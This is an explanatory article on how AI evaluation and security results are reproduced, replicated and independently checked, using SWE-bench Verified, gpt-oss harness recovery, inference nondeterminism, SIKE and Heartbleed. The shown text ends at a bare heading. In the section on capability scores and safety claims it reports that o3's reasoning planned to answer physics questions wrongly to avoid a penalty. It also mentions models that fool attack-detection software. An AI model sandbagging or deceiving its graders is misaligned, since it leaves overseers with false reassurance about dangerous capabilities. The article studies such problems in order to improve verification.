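# Reproducibility and independent verification of AI security and evaluation results

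## What an evaluation result consists of and what it means to check one

An evaluation of an AI system tests what the system can do, or how it behaves when someone attacks or misuses it. The evaluation result is the reported score or finding, together with the conditions under which the evaluator obtained it. Such results shape decisions about release, funding and deployment (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026). Most people who rely on a result had no part in the test and see only a number. Independent verification covers the ways they can check whether the number is genuine, whether repeating the test would produce it again, and whether it means what its publisher thinks it means.

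A coding score is a convenient example because nearly all of its ingredients are public. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers) of 500 programming tasks. SWE-bench (2025), from the benchmark's own team, reports an August 2025 run in which GPT-5 mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, solved about 60% of them. That score is no longer impressive. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a commercial evaluator's leaderboard, listed a model at 97% on 1 September 2026.

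### From a bug report to a percentage

Each task starts from a bug report or request, called an issue, that was filed on GitHub against one of 12 open-source Python projects and has since been fixed. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from a larger original set, with three reviewers per task. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of them, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests might reject a correct fix. It chose the final 500 from the remainder by keeping as many long tasks as it could and drawing the others at random. Even so, the reviewers judged that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for only 45, so a score of 60% mostly reflects performance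 on short tasks.

The name "GPT-5 mini" does not fully identify what the SWE-bench team tested. The model has settings such as reasoning effort, which controls how much it works through a problem before answering, and the team left that at the default, medium. Results can also depend on the company that hosts the model, since evaluators usually access it through a host over the internet. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a case with a different OpenAI model in which one host never correctly received the reasoning setting, so all three effort levels performed alike.

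A language model only produces text, so software called a harness has to turn that text into action. The harness gives the model its tasks and tools, runs it and collects its answers. (Many writers call the prompts and tools around the model a "scaffold" and use "harness" only for the machinery outside the scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues draw this distinction but concede that it blurs in practice.) The harness in this run, mini-SWE-agent, is a short program that sends the model its instructions and the issue. The model replies with some reasoning and exactly one shell command. The harness executes the command in an isolated copy of the project, stopping it if it takes longer than 60 seconds. It then sends back the output, cutting out the middle if there are 10,000 characters or more, and the model replies with its next command. The loop ends when the model submits its work or has used up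 250 steps or three dollars.

The model produces a patch, a list of changes to the code. A grader can be a program, another model or a person. Here it is a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as intended. The model is not shown these tests. Tests that failed before the developers' original fix and passed after it check whether the patch solves the problem. Tests that passed both before and after the fix check whether the patch has broken anything else. A patch gets no credit unless it passes every test in both groups.

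The last step, aggregation, turns 500 verdicts into one percentage. Even this simple step can go wrong. *SWE-bench Verified*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, gives GPT-5 mini's score as 59.9% over all 500 tasks and 59.8% over the 484 that run reliably on Epoch AI's own machines. The two figures are probably swapped. In a single run, 299 out of 500 makes 59.8% and 290 out of 484 makes 59.9%, but no whole number of tasks out of 500 makes 59.9%. A tenth of a point is too small to matter, but readers can catch the likely error only because Epoch AI published both denominators.

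### What a reader cannot learn from the number

Epoch AI also runs this benchmark under the same name and grades results with the same kind of tests, but almost all the other conditions differ.

| | SWE-bench, August 2025 | Epoch AI, since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks counted | 500 | 484 |
| How the model acts | One shell command per turn, read out of the model's text | Shell, file editor and patch tool, through a tool-calling interface |
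| Limit per task | 250 steps or $3 | 2 million new tokens (word fragments) and 20 million re-read from a cache |
| Reminder of remaining budget | None | After every turn |

A reader who sees "60% on SWE-bench Verified" does not know which column applies, or whether neither does. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. The harness alone can move a score by more than ten points. Results from different versions of one harness may not be comparable either, as SWE-bench warns on its leaderboard about releases 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent. When Epoch AI overhauled its set-up in February 2026, scores for the same models rose significantly.

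A reader also can't tell from the percentage alone whether the model could have looked up the answers, or how much luck affected the score. Each project's later history contains the human fix, so Epoch AI deletes that history and cuts off network access. If we treat the 500 tasks as a random sample from a larger set of similar tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so a rival model at 62% is not clearly better.

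### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means obtaining a consistent result with the original materials. To reproduce the 60%, one can run the command that the SWE-bench team gave at the end of its post, which took the team about an hour and a half and cost $18 with GPT-5 mini. Replication means testing the same claim with independently built materials or methods, so to replicate the claim behind the 60%, one might write a new harness and collect fresh issues from other projects. Epoch AI's runs fall between the two because they keep the tasks but change the harness.

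These definitions match those in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which are meant for all the sciences. Other authors have used the two words the other way round. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces the older computational usage to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout. From about 1990, he required his students to leave their theses in a state where a colleague could rebuild every figure with one command, and he called this reproducibility. Chris Drummond swapped the terms in a 2009 workshop paper, giving little justification beyond that he thought it reasonable, and others followed. Experimental scientists had a better reason to object to Claerbout's usage, because chemists had long used "reproducibility" for agreement between different laboratories with different equipment (Plesser, 2018, *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*).

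The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, reversed its definitions of replicability and reproducibility in 2020. Under its 2016 definitions, replicability meant that a different team got the same result with the author's own artifacts (the code, data and other files behind a result), and reproducibility meant that the team built everything afresh. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two, so that "Results Reproduced" now means that an independent group obtained the result with the author's artifacts, and "Results Replicated" means that the group used artifacts "which they develop completely independently". ACM did not change the documents it had already badged, so "Results Replicated" on a paper from 2019 means what "Results Reproduced" means on a paper from 2021. *Computer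 Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) uses the terms in a third way, with reproducibility meaning that someone else can rerun an experiment and replicability meaning that the rerun gives the same result. Because usage varies this much, it is sensible to rely on the definition a source gives rather than on the label.

The National Academies expect many computations to give nearly bit-for-bit identical results when repeated. Evaluators cannot get this from GPT-5 mini because it does not accept a temperature setting, which they use to reduce the randomness in a model's output. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) has a more usable standard. The results should agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, and the differences should not change the paper's main claims. If a paper reports that a model solves about 60% of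 tasks, a rerun at 58% would be consistent with that claim, but it would undo a claim that the model beat a rival by one point.

### Whether it happened, whether it repeats, whether it supports the conclusion

Checking an evaluation result includes checking that the run took place and produced the reported outcome. Keita and Homan print two tables of plausible results for a text classifier and ask the reader to pick the one that came from a real experiment, though neither did. They point out that releasing the code does not settle the matter, because an author can supply a working program and still report numbers from a different, more favourable run. Even a rerun might not expose an invented figure of 60% if the guess was close to the real result.

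Reproduction and replication address the separate question of whether the result comes out the same again. If it does not, the cause may be an error, a lucky run or a condition that the publisher forgot to mention, none of which need involve dishonesty.

An evaluation result also includes the inferences people draw from the score. Kirgis and colleagues describe two, from score to capability and from capability to usefulness or safety in real deployment. Either can be wrong even when the score is reproducible. For example, a model that copies the fix from a project's history will pass the tests every time. Even without cheating, passing the tests is weak evidence of real usefulness. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the automatic grader, using private copies of the projects restored to their historical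 state. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, half of the passing solutions were unfit to merge. At that rate, projects would accept about 150 of GPT-5 mini's 299 successful solutions, although METR's finding may not apply to this model.

Plesser recommends a vocabulary from Steven Goodman and co-authors that distinguishes three kinds of reproducibility: *methods* reproducibility (enough detail to repeat the procedure exactly), *results* reproducibility (the same results from an independent study) and *inferential* reproducibility (the same conclusions). It has no term for whether the original run occurred.

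### Capability scores and safety claims

A result such as "solves 60%" describes how a model performed on a list of tasks. The claim that a model "withstands attack" also covers attacks nobody has tried yet, and the claim that it is "below the danger threshold" covers abilities that testers may have failed to draw out. Failed attacks therefore cannot prove that a model is secure, however many there are, though one successful attack can disprove it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark percentage as descriptive, but as part of a safety claim once a paper uses it to argue that a model is fit for release, falls on one side of a threshold, or has adequate safeguards.

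The same score can be used to advertise a model and to judge whether it is dangerous, and an error in the score does different harm in each case. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of its measures for the "Medium" level of risk from model autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. It found that the original tasks understated what models could do. GPT-4o, then its leading model, solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of the cleaned one. Scores rose even among tasks of equal difficulty, so an easier mix does not explain the whole jump. A score that is too low can make a company lose sales of a coding assistant, but it also gives false reassurance to anyone relying on the statement that a model is *not yet* capable of something. Models can add to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which the reasoning text of OpenAI's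 o3 contained a plan to answer physics questions wrongly because a high score would bring a penalty.

Safety claims therefore need more material behind them. For a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, Vishwarupe and colleagues ask for the prompts, the judging procedure, the exact model version and the scoring rules. If an outside team reports that a model gives no "uplift" above a set threshold towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a checker needs the test protocol, the threshold and the reason for setting it there. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, developers almost never publish the protocol or the reason. Their position paper argues for stricter rules, but its list of required materials doesn't depend on its criticism of developers.

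### Who produces results, and four grounds for believing them

Developers test their own models and publish the results when they release the models. Governments also run testing institutes, among them the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The non-profit METR and the company Vals AI evaluate models too, and academics both build benchmarks and run them. These groups often work together. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified with the researchers who built the original benchmark, and the paper by Kirgis and colleagues has authors from Princeton, the UK institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research. It can also be unclear who ran a given test. Epoch AI, for example, shows its own results alongside others it gathers from leaderboards and primary sources.

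An outsider has four ways to come to believe any of these claims. The first is to rerun the test, which costs $18 and shows whether the 60% comes out again, but not whether the original run happened. The second is to inspect the log, the full record of instructions, model outputs, tool calls, environment responses and grading, where a copied fix would be visible. The third is to change the tasks, the harness or (for a security claim) the attack, and see whether the finding still holds, which tests the conclusion most directly. Often none of these is possible because the tasks are secret or the model is unreleased. The fourth is to trust an issuer, a person or body that vouches for the result.

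Two cryptographic tools help establish what an issuer has vouched for. One is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can in practice find two files with the same one. If an evaluator publishes the hash of a log today and releases the log next year, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the file is the same.

A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a file and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It proves that the key holder signed exactly that file, but not that its contents are true. Keita and Homan want every reported experiment to carry an attestation, which is a signed statement of which program ran on which inputs. Because a signature can't show that the statement is true, they insist that the secret key belong to someone other than the author.

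## Why a result that others can check is often more credible than one they must take on trust

A signature shows who vouched for a result, but readers still have to decide how much to trust that person. Suppose two developers each report that their model withstood 95% of attempted attacks. One publishes the attacks, the model's replies and the grading rules, while the other publishes only the percentage. Most people would trust the first figure more, even if nobody has yet used the materials to check it. They would usually be right to, although this depends on conditions that don't always hold.

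### The argument for checkability

People with no stake in a result can find its errors. A developer's staff may want a score to be high, and even careful staff may share the assumption that produced a mistake. For example, Epoch AI's two scores for GPT-5 mini were probably swapped, an error that any reader with a calculator can find.

Releasing the materials needed to check a claim also puts the author at risk. Suppose an author privately doubts a claim, stands to gain G if it holds up and to lose L if someone refutes it, and expects refutation with probability q. Publishing benefits the author on average only if (1 − q)G is greater than qL. If nobody can check the claim, q is zero and publishing always benefits the author. If q is 0.83, G has to be about five times L. Authors who doubt their results therefore have a reason to correct them or not publish, so willingness to release the materials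 is some evidence of sincerity even before anyone examines them. It is evidence only of sincerity, because an author who is honestly mistaken will release them just as readily.

When others can check a result, the reader does not need to judge the author's character. They can ask who has tried to refute the claim, how they tried, and what they found. The reader must still trust the checkers, but this trust is less demanding. The checkers can be hostile rivals, and most of them can be careless, as long as one competent person examines the result and reports what they find.

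### Kerckhoffs and Merton

In security, the argument is usually traced to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. His 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire* set six requirements for a military cipher. The second requires that the system not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Only the key, which users can memorise and change, has to stay secret. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle.

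Kerckhoffs himself argued for the principle on practical grounds, because an army has to give its tables, codebooks or machines to many people, and any battle might expose them. The original principle, then, is that designers should assume the enemy knows the system, which doesn't imply that the public will find the flaws.

Kerckhoffs complained about confidence in untested ciphers. French experts were recommending ones that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He blamed this partly on authors who made sweeping claims, and partly on the decline in the study of codebreaking after the closing of the *cabinets noirs*, the government offices that had read private mail. During the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered dispatch reached the war ministry while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and the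 officer read it within a few hours. The ministry thus learned by accident that the cipher was weak, which a deliberate test would have shown. Kerckhoffs wanted the ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, students could pass on to anyone and neighbouring countries could copy.

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1942) made a related argument about science, describing four norms to which scientists hold each other. *Universalism* requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria set in advance, whoever makes it. *Communism* makes findings common property, so secrecy violates it. *Disinterestedness* restrains scientists from pursuing their own interests at the expense of the truth. *Organised scepticism* requires them to suspend judgement and examine beliefs by empirical and logical standards.

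Merton used these norms to explain why fraud in science seemed so rare. He thought the more plausible explanation was that scientists seldom benefited from cheating, because their results were verifiable and fellow experts examined them closely. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists were unusually honest. But he gave no count of frauds, and the record contains only detected ones, so a short list could also result from weak scrutiny.

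He also saw that lay people often cannot tell real scientific authority from an imitation, and that they depend on qualified scientists to police each other. Someone who cannot run an AI evaluation is in the same position. Published materials help them only if others are able and willing to use those materials.

### What five checkers are worth

Suppose that 20% of published claims are wrong. Five people check each claim independently, and each has a 0.3 probability of catching a wrong one. A wrong claim gets past all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Out of 1,000 claims, 200 are wrong and about 34 of those survive, alongside the 800 correct ones. The chance that a surviving claim is wrong is therefore

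0.2 × 0.7⁵ / (0.2 × 0.7⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 0.04,

or about 4%. With no checkers it stays at 20%. The improvement is large even though every one of the five misses most errors.

The calculation assumes that the checkers actually check the claim, that they never reject a correct one, and that the reader hears about every error they find. It also assumes that all wrong claims are equally easy to catch and that checkers miss errors independently of one another. Changing these assumptions can remove most of the benefit.

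| Situation | Chance that a surviving claim is wrong |
|---|---|
| No checkers | 20% |
| Five independent checkers | 4% |
| Ten independent checkers | 0.7% |
| Five checkers who use the same method and catch or miss every error together | 15% |
| Five independent checkers, but outsiders cannot see the error in half of the wrong claims (each catches the other half with probability 0.6) | 11% |
| Five potential checkers, each with a one in ten chance of looking at all | 18% |

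Five people who rerun the same code with the same faulty grader are close to the fourth row, because together they provide about as much checking as one person. In the fifth row, the average checker still catches 30% of wrong claims overall, but the result is much worse because adding more outsiders doesn't help catch an error that none of them can see.

An authority can do as well as the five checkers. If it approves every correct claim and 17% of wrong ones, an approved claim again has a 4% chance of being wrong. But the reader needs a way to know the authority's error rate. A reader who thinks it equally likely that the authority approves 17% or 90% of wrong claims should put the chance that an approved claim is wrong at about 12%. Someone could estimate the error rate more precisely by submitting claims with known errors and counting how many are approved, or by re-examining a sample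 of approved claims. Both methods require the authority's work to be at least partly checkable.

Readers may not know the strangers' error rate either, but they can find out who checked the result, what methods those people used and what errors they have caught before. A reader who is still unconvinced can also add a check, which someone who has only an authority's approval cannot do. A sixth checker as good as the others would lower the 4% to just under 3%.

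### SIKE and eleven years of open review

SIKE is a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. It is based on the SIDH protocol, which David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. SIKE's designers submitted it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was choosing new encryption standards through an open process. In *Round 4 Submissions*, NIST invites comments on the candidates and promises to post all relevant ones in full. According to Communications of the ACM, NIST accepted 69 of 82 candidates for the first round and had narrowed its list to eight, including SIKE, by July 2022.

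Until then, attackers had made little headway. In their conference talk *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru (2023) list general-purpose attacks that were far too slow, one attack that worked only with unbalanced parameters, and one that worked only if a user kept the same SIDH key. SIKE's design allowed long-term keys. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for solving a scaled-down version.

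On 22 July 2022, seventeen days after SIKE advanced to NIST's fourth round, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium told SIKE's designers that they had broken the scheme. They posted their paper and code eight days later. Users of SIDH must exchange some extra information about points on a curve to arrive at the same key. Castryck and Decru (2022) combined this information with a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani to test guesses about the secret key piece by piece. On a single processor core, their program recovered a key in about an hour at SIKE's lowest security level and in less than 21 hours at its highest.

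Others could check the attack for themselves because its code was published. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, slides dated two days after the paper appeared, announced a live attempt to reproduce the result, in which the original code would solve Microsoft's challenge in under five minutes. By 8 August, Pope (2022), in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, had described a version for a different mathematics program, which was closer to a replication. Researchers at the University of Bristol proposed a second attack, as FedScoop reported. The designers conceded, and the SIKE project's website, *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation*, now warns that the scheme is insecure and that nobody should use it. NIST decided not to standardise it.

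Open review worked here in the sense that outsiders found the flaw before SIKE became a standard. NIST's decision on the fourth-round candidates was still 18 to 24 months away, according to FedScoop. But finding the flaw took eleven years from the original proposal, despite public designs, motivated experts and eventually a cash prize. The designers' openness was good evidence that they believed in their scheme, but they were still wrong. In terms of the worked example, any one checker had a tiny chance of finding the flaw until somebody applied the right theorem, and more attempts with the known attacks did little to raise that chance. A reader in early 2022 could reasonably have trusted SIKE more than a secret cipher of the same age, but should have kept some doubt about both.

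### Heartbleed and code that few people read

SIKE had plenty of attentive reviewers. Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, lasted for two years in code that anyone could read. OpenSSL is free encryption software that much of the web relied on. It let a computer check that a connection was alive by sending a short "heartbeat" message, along with the message's length, for the other computer to send back. The developer who added this feature at the end of 2011 forgot to make the program compare the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and get back whatever lay next to it in the receiver's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys.

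Another member of the project reviewed the change and missed the omission. The faulty version came out in March 2012. The bug became public only in April 2014, after a Google researcher and the Finnish security company Codenomicon independently found it.

A competent programmer could find this error by reading the right lines with the right question in mind, without any obscure mathematics. But OpenSSL had a very small team and little money, and most of the companies that depended on it left the checking to others. That is close to the last row of the table, where five people could check a claim but each has only a one in ten chance of doing so. A surviving claim is then wrong 18% of the time, which is hardly better than the 20% with no checkers.

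A result that others can check may never have been checked. When a developer releases its prompts and logs, readers can give it some credit for risking that others will find errors, provided that it expected someone to look. To give the result more credit than that, they need to know that someone did check it, and how.

AI safety research may have few such checks. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems' aims and behaviour compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one met Navaie's standard for transparency, so missing materials may partly explain this. The study was a pilot with a single coder, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from 0 to 27.8%.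 It will also tend to miss checks made after publication, since a paper can't cite later work.

### What an authority has that strangers lack

The case for relying on an authority instead is strong, because outsiders can check only what a developer chose to publish. If the developer ran a test twenty times and released only the best run, the released code and logs may look perfect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable AI systems, because many details are legitimately confidential and take experts to interpret. It points out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld bad findings. An assessor with confidential access could ask for the other nineteen runs, interview the staff and examine a model before its release.

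It takes specialists to judge whether a test of biological-weapons knowledge is meaningful, and a government institute can hire them, while a crowd of volunteers may not include any. Authorities can also pay people to spend weeks reviewing dull material, and OpenSSL lacked reviewers paid to do this. An authority that approves a false claim may lose clients, its accreditation or a lawsuit, whereas a stranger who skims the code and calls it fine risks almost nothing.

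These advantages are greatest for errors that outsiders can't see. If half of the wrong claims contain such an error, a claim that passes five outside checkers still has an 11% chance of being wrong. That chance would be 4% for a claim that passes an authority with enough access to catch 83% of all wrong claims. The authority is therefore the better check for results of this kind, provided that it does catch that many.

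Readers cannot tell from an auditor's access and expertise whether its audit is sound. Liability does not help if nobody outside can discover a mistake, and an auditor may also be reluctant to fail a client that pays it. To address this, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund assessments of the quality of audits and auditors, and to make these assessments public. Their proposal would keep the evidence confidential but let the public learn how good the auditors are.

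### The "evidential inversion"

Outsiders may be least able to check the claims that most need checking. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this an "evidential inversion". They argue that in most of machine learning, people expect more disclosure for more consequential claims, but that for safety claims about the most capable models, the relationship is often reversed.

Their central evidence is a table that rates the reproducibility of five kinds of claim, ordered from least to most consequential. They rate standard image-recognition results as high, general capability benchmarks as moderate, safety evaluations as low, summaries of attempts to elicit weapons knowledge as minimal, and conclusions about risks to society as a whole as near zero. The order is plausible, but the ratings are the authors' own judgements. They do not report how many claims they examined or what rule they used to rate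 them, so another researcher could not repeat the exercise and compare the answers.

The other evidence Vishwarupe and colleagues cite is relevant, but it does not show that developers disclose less as the stakes rise. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave AI developers an average of 40 points out of 100, and Vishwarupe and colleagues say that no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its test questions. These findings suggest that developers disclose too little in general. They also cite research on misleading comparisons of attack success rates and on models that fool the software meant to detect successful attacks. That research is a reason to distrust some safety scores, whether or not disclosure falls as the stakes rise.

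Vishwarupe and colleagues' most detailed case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, but key sections remain redacted and outsiders cannot reproduce the safety-relevant results, which fits the inversion. Yet Vishwarupe and colleagues also note that the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated the model independently, which is more outside attention than most image-recognition papers receive. Ranking claims by reproducibility alone therefore does not show which have been checked least, because competent outsiders may have examined a result that the public cannot reproduce.

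The image-recognition results in the table come from a field with public datasets, while the safety claims concern commercial models and sometimes dangerous knowledge. Commercial secrecy and the risk of misuse could explain much of the difference, even if developers never withheld anything because the stakes were high. A better test would take capability and safety claims about the same models, with one group of people rating how much depends on each claim and another recording which materials outsiders can obtain. Without such a study, the inversion is a reasonable hypothesis supported by some good examples. Vishwarupe and colleagues have a stronger case for the narrower point that developers often publish important safety conclusions without enough material for an outsider to rerun the tests.

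## Rerunning an evaluation

Even when a developer releases a model, outsiders may lack something they need to rerun a test. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and anyone can download and run them on their own hardware. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are public too. OpenAI reported that the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, solved 60.7% of them at its high reasoning setting, but it did not release its harness or say which tools the model had. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) describes working out the tools, building a harness and checking the figure.

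### Recovering an undisclosed harness

Outside results had given some reason to doubt OpenAI's scores. OpenAI published 62.4% for the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, but the SWE-bench leaderboard, which uses an open-source harness, listed 26%. In the logs of the leaderboard run, Mavrin found 860 calls to apply_patch, a tool the harness didn't have. OpenAI's own coding software has an editing tool by that name, and Mavrin concluded that the model had learned to use it in training rather than hallucinated it.

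He then searched for other tools the model expected. He gave it 651 passages of reasoning from agent logs, defined no tools, and recorded what it tried to call. The most common calls were to a tool for running shell commands (4.8%) and one for listing a project's folders (3.4%). When he asked the model to list its tools, it named more than 170, most of them made up, so he compared these descriptions with the calls it made. The final set of tools let the model run commands, list folders, search, open files and apply patches.

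The message format also mattered. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on a format called Harmony, which keeps reasoning, tool calls and final answers in separate channels. The server software that Mavrin knew of converts Harmony into a more common chat format, which may distort the model's output, so he adapted mini-SWE-agent to read and write Harmony directly. OpenAI's guide puts the tool definitions in the "developer" message, which holds the task instructions, but the model called the tools reliably only when Mavrin moved the definitions to the "system" message, which comes first.

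With the tools and format in place, his scores came very close to OpenAI's on both SWE-bench Verified and AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Test of gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Mavrin | Mavrin's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium reasoning | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

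Like Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified, this work falls between reproduction and replication. Mavrin knew which numbers he was aiming for and could have adjusted the harness until it produced them, though that is a less likely explanation when it matches three figures. At the high setting, the model often ran out of room for its own text, and Mavrin restarted those attempts until they reached an answer. Counting them as failures would have lowered his 60.4%, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it treated such cases. His result is good evidence that the model can score about 60% with suitable tools, but weaker evidence about what OpenAI did.

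Mavrin also blamed the harness for the 36-point gap on gpt-oss-120b, but did not rerun that model. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's cloud division built their own harness, reproduced OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified score for gpt-oss-20b and exceeded its score for gpt-oss-120b. The 26% score for gpt-oss-120b was therefore a large underestimate of what the model could do. The same mistake in a test for dangerous capabilities would make a model seem safer than it is.

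### Other differences between runs

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the server usually picks one at random. OpenAI recommends a temperature of 1 for gpt-oss, which keeps this randomness, so two runs will differ. How much their results differ depends on what the evaluator measures. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, reran a study of whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could find security flaws in code. Over 30 runs of one configuration, accuracy stayed between 50% and 54%, but precision, the share of flagged code that had a flaw, ranged from 50% to 82%. The original paper had reported a precision of 75.2%, so a single rerun could have made that figure look far too high or somewhat too low.

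A model's answers can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, where the server always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, according to Suiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*.

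The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes the changes in order to varying server load. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because graphics processors do many calculations at once, but when Thinking Machines repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one of these processors, every result was identical. The differences from rounding are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

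*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also describes software the researchers wrote to keep the order of calculations fixed at any batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers came out the same, but the model ran more slowly. Outsiders can use this fix with a model they have downloaded, but not with one they reach through a company's servers. The experiment compared the wording of the answers, not their correctness, so it does not show how much a benchmark score would change.

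The evaluator's machines can also affect scores, especially when tasks have time limits. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Gupta and colleagues found that how fast the model server ran, how many jobs shared a machine, how commands were grouped, and how much time and memory were allowed could each move scores by 5 to 10 points.

A commercial model may also have changed or disappeared. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers about language models from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of the 69 papers that used OpenAI models, 18 came with code and data that looked complete, though ten of these artifacts did not specify the exact model version. The team could run the experiments from only five of the 18 papers and could not fully reproduce any of them, though two looked partly reproducible. One of the five reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9%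 of Python programs into other languages. The team had to guess the version, chose one from June 2023, and got a 95% range of 46% to 55% over 15 runs. They could not tell whether the model was different or the original figure was wrong.

OpenAI promises not to change a dated version of a model in ways that affect its output, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has clearly shown how well this promise holds. A company could also substitute a cheaper model under the same name. Outsiders can look for such changes by saving a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and comparing them with later ones, allowing for random variation. If the answers shift, they know that something has changed, but not whether it was the model, its settings or the software around it. They can do better with a downloadable model, because they can compare a company's answers with those from their own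 copy.

### How far apart two scores must be

Some difference between runs is normal, so a checker needs to know how much to tolerate. A score of p on n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.2 points for a score of 60% on 500 tasks. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 4.3 points. Mavrin calculated his intervals by repeatedly resampling his own results, and the one around his 60.4% is almost exactly this wide. For two scores from separate samples of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 3.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only when the scores are at least about 6 points apart.

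A rerun normally uses the same 500 tasks, however, so allowing a 6-point gap is too generous. Suppose a model always solves 250 of the tasks, never solves 150, and has an even chance on each of the other 100, for an average score of 60%. Only the results on those 100 tasks can change between runs, so the standard error of one run is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5)/500, or 1 point. The standard error of the difference between two runs is 1.4 points, so a gap of 2.8 points, or two standard errors, is already suspicious.

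Evaluators don't know these probabilities, but they can get the same benefit by pairing the results task by task. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first run solved and c the number that only the second run solved. The scores differ by (b − c)/n, and if the two runs are equivalent, the standard error of that difference is about √(b + c)/n. Tasks that both runs solved or both failed count only toward n. In the example, about 50 tasks would change between runs, which again gives a standard error of 1.4 points. If the two runs' results were unrelated apart from their 60% average, about 240 tasks would change, and the standard error would go back up to 3.1 points.

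Suppose a rerun of a 500-task evaluation scores 56% against a published 60%. A checker can't rule out chance from the two percentages alone. If the developer also published the outcome of each task, the checker might find that the rerun failed 35 tasks the original run passed and passed 15 it failed. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 reruns, so the checker should look for a change in the model or harness. This task-by-task comparison applies only to these 500 tasks, and the checker still needs the wider interval to predict performance on new ones.

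### How often research code runs at all

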